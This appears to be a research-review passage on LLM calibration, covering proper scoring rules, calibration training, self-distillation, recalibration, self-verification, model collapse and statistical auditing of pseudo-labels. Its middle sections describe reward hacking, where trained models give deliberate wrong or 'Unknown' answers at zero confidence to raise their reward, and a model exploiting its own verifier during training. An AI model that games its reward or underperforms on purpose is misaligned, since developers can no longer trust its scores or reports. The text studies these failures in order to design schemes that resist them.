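In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. The shares below are calculated from the paper's accuracies and net scores (correct minus wrong).

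| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced GPT-5's correct answers by 7 points and its wrong answers by 30 points. Most users would welcome that tradeoff, but it would lower the model's score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

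Stating the scoring rule in the prompt helped. When the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on less than 75% of the questions it chose to answer, although under the stated rule a question was worth answering only if the model had more than a 75% chance of being right.

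These models date from 2025 and were tested on default settings, so the results are not a fair ranking of the companies. According to a second-hand report by the technology website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had the highest accuracy yet on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark, at 57%. The website also reports that when the model didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate covers the 43% of questions it failed to answer correctly, it answered more than a third of all the questions wrongly.

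### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Developers can also score the confidence itself. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance is $p$, using the score as a penalty gives an average reward of

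$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only at $q = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time scores −0.24 on average if it states 0.6, −0.33 if it states 0.9 and −0.40 if it claims certainty. Penalizing the absolute error $|q-a|$ instead would not be proper, because the same model's average penalty would be $0.6 - 0.2q$, which is lowest when it claims certainty.

The Brier penalty alone has a serious flaw when the model also chooses the answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with a confidence of 0.6, scores −0.24 on average. The model can get a perfect score of 0 by giving a clearly wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Adding 1 for a correct answer fixes this, because the first answer then scores $0.6 - 0.24 = 0.36$ on average and the wrong one still scores 0. In general, if an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its highest average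 score is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which the model gets by stating a confidence of $p$. This score increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

### Training on correctness and calibration together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this combined reward to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model's output contains its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so many questions had too little evidence.

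The table compares this model with one trained only for correctness, using several measures of the latter's confidence. The probe is a linear predictor that takes the model's internal activations as input, and the classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first is right. "Other tasks" are six datasets outside the training domain.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
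|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Compared with training only for correctness, adding the calibration reward lowered accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%) and raised it slightly on the other tasks (56.2% against 53.9%). The model trained only for correctness had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37. A model with 63% accuracy would get the same scores by claiming 100% confidence in every answer, so its stated confidence had become almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

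The figures only partly support the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. On HotpotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed the same. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Asking the model to think about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than rewarding it for calibration. Adding the uncertainty analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the calibration-trained model raised its ECE to 0.09 but cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

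In mathematics, the combined reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy. Briefly fine-tuning the model on written uncertainty analyses first improved calibration further, but accuracy on unrelated tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step. Damani and colleagues found that the model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, especially outside its training domain.

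The method needs correct labels. If a majority vote decided which answers were right, the Brier term would train the model to predict the vote. In the divisibility example, the model would learn to state near-certainty in 28 if 28 reliably won the vote.

### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied when a combined reward still makes deliberate errors worthwhile, which they call confidence reward hacking. They write a reward scheme as two functions of the stated confidence $c$, with $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

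- higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one;
- stating the true chance of being right gives the highest average reward;
- that highest average reward increases with the chance of being right.

For smooth functions, a scheme is non-hackable if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} < 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

Let $f(c)$ and $g(c)$ be the rewards for right and wrong answers given with confidence $c$. The scheme must be proper, and at zero confidence a right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one (using limits where a function has no value at 0). Correctness plus the Brier penalty has $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, so both are 0 at zero confidence and the scheme passes. Doubling the Brier penalty makes $f(0) = -1$, and a logarithmic penalty makes it minus infinity, while $g(0)$ is still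 0, so both schemes fail.

The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt. A deliberate error with confidence near zero gets a reward of about 0 in every column, so a negative number means that the error is rewarded more than an honest attempt.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + double Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
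| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the double penalty, errors pay below a 50% chance of being right, and with the log penalty below about 65%.

The Brier scheme is closely related to the threshold penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold $t$ at random, with density $2(1-t)$, and counts the model's answer only if its stated confidence $c$ exceeds $t$. Averaging the threshold scores over $t$ gives $1-(1-c)^2$ for right answers and $-c^2$ for wrong ones, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues prove that other weightings of the thresholds also give the model no incentive to make deliberate errors.

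Qwen2.5-3B showed hacking on some of the four datasets it was trained on. The table gives accuracy by question difficulty. Its last two columns use a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
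| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + double Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

On HotpotQA, the double penalty lowered accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, the model gave up on every question, including ones it could have learned to answer. On Big-Math, the same scheme did almost no harm. A log penalty with about a fifth of the weight also caused no visible reward hacking, since deliberate errors then increase the reward only when the model has almost no chance of being right. The formula shows when a scheme rewards deliberate errors, but not whether the model will learn to make them during training.

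Whether all of this counts as "hacking" depends on what the developer wants. Some responses said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 50% likely to be right would want that response on questions the model usually gets wrong. Tan and colleagues count abstentions as errors and leave open whether a model should abstain or make a low-confidence attempt. Abstaining early in training has a clear drawback, though, because a model that stops attempting hard questions can no longer learn from its successes on them.

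### Choosing the direction of the error

Non-hackable schemes can still differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Under the Brier scheme, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.04 in expected reward, compared with stating 60%, whether it states 80% or 40%. Under Tan and colleagues' "Brier-log hybrid", with $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, it loses about 0.08 for stating 80% and 0.04 for stating 40%. When a model cannot learn its chances exactly, this asymmetry should push it to state lower confidence.

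The researchers arranged eight schemes on a spectrum from overconfidence to underconfidence, with correctness alone at one end, the Brier scheme in between and the hybrid at the other end. Trained models mostly followed this order, including Gemma 4 E2B, a small model released in 2026. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which the researchers attribute to many badly formatted answers.

Training a model to be cautious can lower its accuracy even when the reward gives it no incentive to fail. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B answered 33.1% of easy questions correctly after training with the hybrid scheme, compared with 53.1% after training on correctness alone. The hybrid is strictly non-hackable in theory, but the theory describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. A developer who wants a cautious model should therefore check accuracy as well as calibration.

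### Training away expressions of doubt

Models also express uncertainty in ordinary words. A reasoning model writes "wait", "maybe" or "let me check" before it tries another approach, so these words may help it find mistakes as well as warn the reader. *No Free Lunch* attributed the late decline in runs that reward confidence to the loss of such words. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of these words when the training answers were all correct.

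In self-distillation, one copy of a model is given the solution to a problem and acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without the solution, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the teacher has the solution, it expresses little uncertainty, so the student learns to write confidently even without the solution.

Kim and colleagues measured how a model's use of doubt words changes when it is given the solution. They used 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved in one to four of eight attempts. Without help, the model's responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 doubt words, counted from a list of ten. With a full solution in the prompt, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 doubt words. Shorter responses explain only part of the drop, because the rate also fell, from about 14 to 5 doubt words per thousand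 tokens.

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Correct, written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

A filter that checked only the final answers would have accepted both datasets. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the doubt words, because the guided responses also left out much of the working. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which a model was trained on its own correct solutions with only the expressions of doubt suppressed. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, but the contest has only 30 problems, so this is a drop from four correct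 answers to two.

Reinforcement learning based on self-distillation lowered the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct labels raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Hiding the teacher's long reasoning and leaving only the written solution made the drop smaller. A model can express somewhat less doubt without losing accuracy, though. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made Qwen3-8B use fewer doubt words, and its accuracy held roughly steady.

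In chemistry, self-distillation shortened the reasoning and quickly improved the training score. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks are. TechTalks' *The paradox of LLM self-distillation* reports that the method learned efficiently from 1 to 128 mathematics problems, with responses up to eight times shorter than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. When the training set grew to hundreds or thousands of problems, the method fell behind on unfamiliar benchmarks. Developers who test only on problems like those in training could easily mistake the model's loss of doubt for greater efficiency.

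### When to recalibrate

Confidence can also drift when a model repeatedly revises its own answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered MMLU questions, then criticised and revised their answers over several rounds. Most of these experiments changed only the prompts, not the weights. ECE tended to rise over the rounds, and by the fifth, the answers with the highest confidence had become less accurate. This resembles the change in Qwen3-1.7B over five rounds of training on its own answers.

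They then tried recalibrating with a fitted temperature (temperature scaling) on three schedules: before the first round, after every round, and only after the last round. The abstract recommends recalibrating after every round, but the results and the conclusion favour a single recalibration at the end, which gave by far the lowest ECE. With either of the other schedules, Llama 2's ECE was higher than with no recalibration.

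A temperature fitted early goes out of date when later training rounds change the logits. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a confidence of 0.90 and is right 75% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 0.75. If later rounds double the gap between the logits without improving accuracy, the raw confidence rises to 0.99. The old temperature then lowers it only to 0.90, and it takes a temperature of 4 to bring it down to 0.75.

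This supports making recalibration the last step before a model reaches users, whatever happened earlier. The poor result for recalibrating every round is harder to explain, because that schedule also ends with a recalibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that the alternating revisions dilute the effect. The models are old, and some of the ECE values are surprisingly large, up to about 0.7 for Llama 2. An overconfident model can reach 0.7 only if it gets no more than 30% of questions right, which is barely better than guessing among four options. For both reasons, the ranking of the schedules needs retesting on current models.

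Developers who use confidence inside the training loop may still need to recalibrate between rounds, because a fixed cut-off of 0.9 selects more and more answers as a model becomes overconfident.

A model's confidence can also become unreliable after release, when users start asking different kinds of questions. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that updates the model during use, without labels, when the questions change. The method trained on 6% to 26% of the incoming questions and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78% on four small models.

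### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it leaves AUROC unchanged if it keeps the scores in the same order.

Two rows of the table from Damani and colleagues' experiment show the difference. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's answer-token probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but they ranked answers better than any other measure in the table, with an AUROC of 0.72. Rescaling could have made them quite useful. The probe looks much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55, and no such rescaling would make it good at finding the wrong answers.

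Much of the calibration reward's benefit on HotpotQA also came from correcting the model's overall level of confidence. Replacing the correctness-only model's stated confidence on every answer with 63%, its actual accuracy, would have lowered its Brier score from 0.37 to $0.63 \times (1 - 0.63) \approx 0.23$. Training with the calibration reward lowered it to 0.21. But users can't decide which answers to check if every answer has the same confidence, and finding the right constant for a new task requires correct labels.

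Temperature scaling can slightly change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when the questions have many possible answers. Suppose one question has two answers with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has a top answer at 0.55 and 45 others at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the two top probabilities become 0.69 and 0.99, so their order reverses. Such a reversal doesn't necessarily rank a correct answer above a wrong one.

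Correcting confidence separately for each subject can improve the ranking more reliably than using one correction for all subjects. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on medical questions, where half its answers are right, and 70% on history questions, where 90% are right, a single increasing function will still rank the medical answers above the history answers. Separate corrections change the confidence to 50% for medicine and 90% for history, which reverses the ranking, but the developer needs correct labels in both subjects.

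## Checking self-generated labels against outside evidence

Most remedies for wrong self-generated labels, including correcting a model's confidence for each subject, require correct labels. For some tasks, a program can supply them at almost no cost. For other tasks, developers have to use an imperfect verifier (a person, program or model that accepts or rejects answers) or pay people to check a small sample.

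### When checking is easier than solving

In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. One way to make 64 from 3, 4, 7 and 25 is $25 \times 3 - 7 - 4$. There are 7,680 ways (many of them equivalent) to order four numbers, place the brackets and choose the operations, but checking a proposed solution takes only three arithmetic steps.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds. He et al. describe two systems that take advantage of this difference. Absolute Zero invents programming tasks and runs code to get the correct answers, while AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematical problems that a program had translated into formal language. Lean can check AlphaProof's proofs but not the translations, so a mistranslated problem can still lead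 to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much a model could gain from an outside check. They trained a transformer to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, which an ordinary numerical routine can compute, and counted a prediction as right if it was within 1%. When the model made a single prediction, it was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, the one it considered most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, but at least one of the 50 was right 60.4% of the time. The model often produced a right answer without ranking it as the most probable.

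### The Countdown test

He et al. used Countdown puzzles to test whether a model can check its own answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. For self-verification, the model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and that verdict became the reward. They compared this reward with the average log-probability of the solution's tokens and with correct labels from a scoring program.

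Both models did much better with self-verification than with the log-probability reward. Reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match the correct ones, dipped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true success rate on the training puzzles kept rising. He et al. interpret the dip as the model starting to exploit its own checker, and the recovery as a sign that self-verification resists reward hacking.

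The recovery is weaker evidence than the rising success rate. If the checker approved every solution, reward accuracy would equal the share of correct solutions, so it would rise as the model improved even though the verdicts contained no information. A reward accuracy just above 0.5 is little better than a coin toss, but training can still work at that level. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the checker approves 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Reward accuracy is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. After the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.85, correct solutions average +0.05 and wrong ones −0.05, so the updates still favour correct solutions.

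The 1.7B base model learned with one wording of the verification prompt but not with the other. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. Its starting accuracy was already higher than the base model's final accuracy. A developer with no correct labels might not find out that they had chosen the wrong prompt.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, along with compilers and proof checkers. But the model is checking its own work, and only the rules of arithmetic are external. The dip in reward accuracy shows that the model's checking can get worse during training. Self-verification uses a skill the model already has (checking sums) to improve one it lacks (searching for solutions), so it cannot help if the model makes the same mistake when it checks.

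### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps each correct label with probability $\phi$ and each wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct labels are in the majority among those it keeps if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

If 60% of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 360 correct labels and 180 wrong ones. The threshold $p_\star$ is 0.75 for this verifier, compared with 0.5 without verification.

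Feng and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions and unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the kept labels becomes as accurate as possible if $p$ is below $p_\star$ and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that this analysis treats wrong labels as random noise. If the model and the verifier both double-count on every question of one kind, most labels for that kind are wrong even if $p$ is far below $p_\star$ overall, and more data will not correct them.

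The eigenvalue experiment supports the general idea better than the exact threshold. Feng and colleagues trained new transformers on the first model's predictions. With 10 million unchecked predictions, 50 times the number of original training examples, the new model was less accurate than the first. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. They then weakened the verifier so that it let through a fixed share of the wrong predictions. The new model beat the first once $p_\star$ reached about 0.65, when the verifier let through about 54% of the wrong predictions.

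They describe 0.65 as close to the old model's error rate, as the theory predicts, but the old model was right only 20.2% of the time, so its error rate was about 80%. Near misses may explain the difference. Two thirds of the old model's predictions were within 2% of the correct values, so many that counted as wrong were still useful for training.

A model that is better at a task is not always better at selecting training data for it. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to write news summaries and selected some of them for further training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting the Llama-2 summaries with the highest probability under Llama-3 worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting by Llama-2's own probabilities worked better, and the retrained model outperformed the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that this selection favoured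 summaries that were easy to learn from. The retraining data also included summaries of many articles that were not in the original training set.

The estimated values of $p_\star$ correctly predicted that Llama-2 would select better than Llama-3. A developer can run this test before training, since estimating $\phi$ and $\psi$ takes only a small labelled sample. The best selection method in the experiment compared each summary with one written by a person. Training on the top 12.5% gave better results than training on all the human summaries, but this method saved no human work because it needed a human summary of every article.

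### Early gains and the verifier's own errors

Yi and colleagues studied repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. In their theory, the model predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$ using weights $\theta$, and the verifier has its own estimate of those weights, $\theta_c$. It accepts a generated example only if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where a smaller $r$ makes it stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Rejecting examples far from the verifier's estimate removes some of the model's random error, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's errors. A single round therefore helps if it removes more error than it adds.

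Over many rounds, the model converges to $\theta_c$ if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Strictness affects the speed of convergence but not the endpoint. For example, suppose the model estimates a single number, the verifier's estimate is 0.5 too high, and each round moves the model a fifth of the way towards that estimate. The table shows the errors of three models with different starting points.

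| Rounds | Starts 2 too low | Starts 2 too high | Starts 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.78 | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| 7 | −0.02 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first model is almost exactly right after seven rounds, then gets worse. The second improves and levels off. The third starts out better than the verifier, so every round makes it worse. All three could keep improving only if the verifier had no systematic error.

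Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's FID (a distance from real images, so lower is better) improved quickly and then levelled off, with a best value of 21.17. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images reached 17.56. With weaker verifiers, the generator levelled off earlier or got worse. The strong verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so its filtering passed on information from a large real dataset.

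The amount of data per round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that with reward-based filtering and a constant amount of data per round, performance first improved and then declined. When the amount increased each round, performance generally rose, and more smoothly. This fits Yi and colleagues' theorem, which requires the number of accepted examples to grow. Larger samples add less noise, but they do not correct a verifier's bias.

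### Why self-verification can prevent collapse or hasten it

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its outputs by confidence, with no outside check. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection can make collapse happen sooner. Both results can be true because they assume different kinds of filter.

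According to Sumit and colleagues, Fu and colleagues keep the original base model fixed and use it to score several candidate answers to each prompt. A fixed scorer cannot become more overconfident from round to round, and choosing among answers to the same prompt does not necessarily remove whole subjects from the data. The guarantee presumably also requires the base model's scores to be a reasonable guide to quality. In Sumit and colleagues' own test, keeping the more confident half of the answers increased overconfidence. That test compared answers across different questions, so it could favour some questions over others.

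Qiao and colleagues consider a verifier that keeps the samples closest to one preferred point. The model is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fitted to all the data so far, including the original real data. Keeping the old data would stop the variance from falling to zero if there were no selection, but with selection the model's average moves to the preferred point and its variance falls to zero, roughly as $t^{-\psi}$ after $t$ rounds, where $\psi$ measures how strongly each round of selection reduces variety.

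The model's variance can collapse even if the preferred point is exactly the true average, because the verifier may select too strongly for typical samples. Suppose it keeps the half of the samples closest to that point. In one dimension, that half has 14% of the full variance. The batch added in round $t$ makes up $1/(t+1)$ of the data, so the round multiplies the model's variance by $1 - 0.86/(t+1)$. The variance falls to 57% of its original value after one round, 14% after ten and 2% after a hundred.

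Losing variety does no harm when a question has only one correct answer, but in synthetic medical records it means losing rare patients. Qiao and colleagues consider hospitals and banks that cannot share their records, so each judges synthetic data against its own. A hospital that treats few children might reject realistic records of children as atypical. Qiao and colleagues propose combining information from several institutions into a shared reference without exchanging the raw records, and report that this reduced the loss of variety.

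Fresh real data can be biased in the same way. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* that a model that receives new real data in every round can converge to the true distribution. But if all the real data come from the same biased source, the model converges to that source's distribution.

### What 200 human checks can establish

People can measure the quality of a large set of pseudo-labels by checking a small random sample. If they find 24 errors in 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 12%, with an approximate 95% interval of

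$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} = 0.12 \pm 0.045$$

or 7.5% to 16.5%. The interval is almost the same for ten thousand pseudo-labels as for ten million, so an audit becomes relatively cheaper as the dataset grows. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks. The people checking should work out their own answers before they see the pseudo-labels, since a plausible wrong answer could influence them.

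An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one group of questions. Suppose the model gets 90% of the questions in a group wrong, the group makes up 5% of all questions, and the error rate on the rest is 7.9%. The overall rate is still 12%. A sample of 200 would contain about ten questions from the group, and these would account for about nine of the 24 errors. The checkers would probably notice this if they read the errors, but not if they only counted them. If the group made up only 0.5% of the questions, 37% of such samples would contain no questions from it.

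Developers can sample labels separately from each topic, language or question type. Small groups need more checks than one might expect. If people check 30 labels from a group and find no errors, the group's true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

### Sampling by confidence band

Confidence is a convenient way to group labels because the model can supply it for every label. Suppose a model labels 100,000 questions with the same mix of confidence and error as in the earlier threshold example, and people check 100 labels from each confidence band.

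| Confidence | Share of all labels | Errors in 100 checks | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 50% | 5 | 5% ± 4 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30% | 20 | 20% ± 8 points |
| Below 0.7 | 20% | 50 | 50% ± 10 points |

The checkers find 75 errors in 300 labels, but the overall error rate is not 25%, because the sample contains too many low-confidence labels. Weighting each band by its share gives the correct estimate:

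$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.185$$

This estimate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, compared with 4.4 for a simple random sample of 300. More importantly, the developer learns how reliable each band is and can use this to choose a confidence cut-off.

If training will use only the labels above 0.9, most of the checks should go to those labels, even though errors are rarer there. Using all 300 checks in that band would give an estimated error rate of 5%, with a margin of 2.5 percentage points, and about 15 errors to read. In the earlier example, three fifths of the errors in this band were double-counting mistakes, so about nine of the 15 would be too. A developer could then write a program to check those questions, or leave them out of training.

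### Prediction-powered inference

Developers can also combine a few correct labels with many pseudo-labels in a single estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It uses the pseudo-labels to make a first estimate, then corrects that estimate by the average error found in the checked sample. For an average over $N$ pseudo-labels $f_i$ and $n$ checked examples with correct labels $y_j$, the formula is

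$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 100,000 solutions is correct, and a judge model approves 70% of them. People check 200 of the solutions and find that the judge approved 20 wrong ones and rejected four correct ones. The correction is $(4-20)/200 = -0.08$, which lowers the estimated share of correct solutions from 70% to 62%.

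| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 70% | 0.3 points |
| 200 human labels alone | about 62% | 6.7 points |
| Both, with the correction | 62% | 4.7 points |

The judge's verdicts alone give a very precise but wrong estimate. Combining them with the human labels gives about the same precision as 415 human labels alone. Precision improves because the judge is right on most solutions, so the corrections vary less than the labels do. If the judge disagreed with people on more than about 24% of solutions, with its two kinds of error balanced, including its verdicts in this formula would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving less weight to poor predictions.

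The correction works even when the judge makes the same mistake every time, unlike methods that assume random label errors. It requires the checked sample to be drawn at random from the same set of solutions. It also corrects only the average, so after the audit the developer knows that about 8% too many solutions were approved, but not which unchecked ones were wrong.

The same idea can correct a training loss:

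$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i, f_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\ell(x_j,y_j)-\ell(x_j,f_j)\right]$$

where $\ell(x, y)$ is the loss on question $x$ with label $y$. If the divisibility question is in the checked sample, the second sum adds the loss for 24 and subtracts the loss for 28. Averaged over possible random samples, the gradient is the one that correct labels would give. But a particular sample may contain no questions of the kind that the model gets wrong, and then it provides no direct correction for them. Like the noise-corrected DPO loss, this one also has no lower bound, so a large model could keep reducing it by making 28 ever less likely on that one question.

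### Costs, and tasks with no cheap check

Checking 200 short answers takes ten hours at three minutes each. Checking 200 mathematical proofs would take 400 hours of expert time at two hours each. Automatic checks take little effort per answer but need work in advance. One pass through 17,000 programming problems with eight solutions each would require 136,000 test runs, which is easy for a computer, but somebody has to write good tests for every problem first.

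Many tasks have no easy check. People may disagree about whether an essay is good, and the results of medical or career advice may take years to appear. Even a factual summary can be slow to check, because the checker has to read the source to notice what is missing. For such tasks, a developer may have to use a judge model and spend much of the budget auditing it.

Existing text is another source of outside evidence. He and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for predicting the next words of real documents, or for reconstructing an input from its own output. Nemotron-CrossThink turns questions and answers from the web, on subjects such as law and physics, into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. These methods need no new human labels, and text is plentiful. But a model can earn a reward for predicting a false statement that appears in a document, or for reconstructing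 a text from a clumsy translation that keeps the information.
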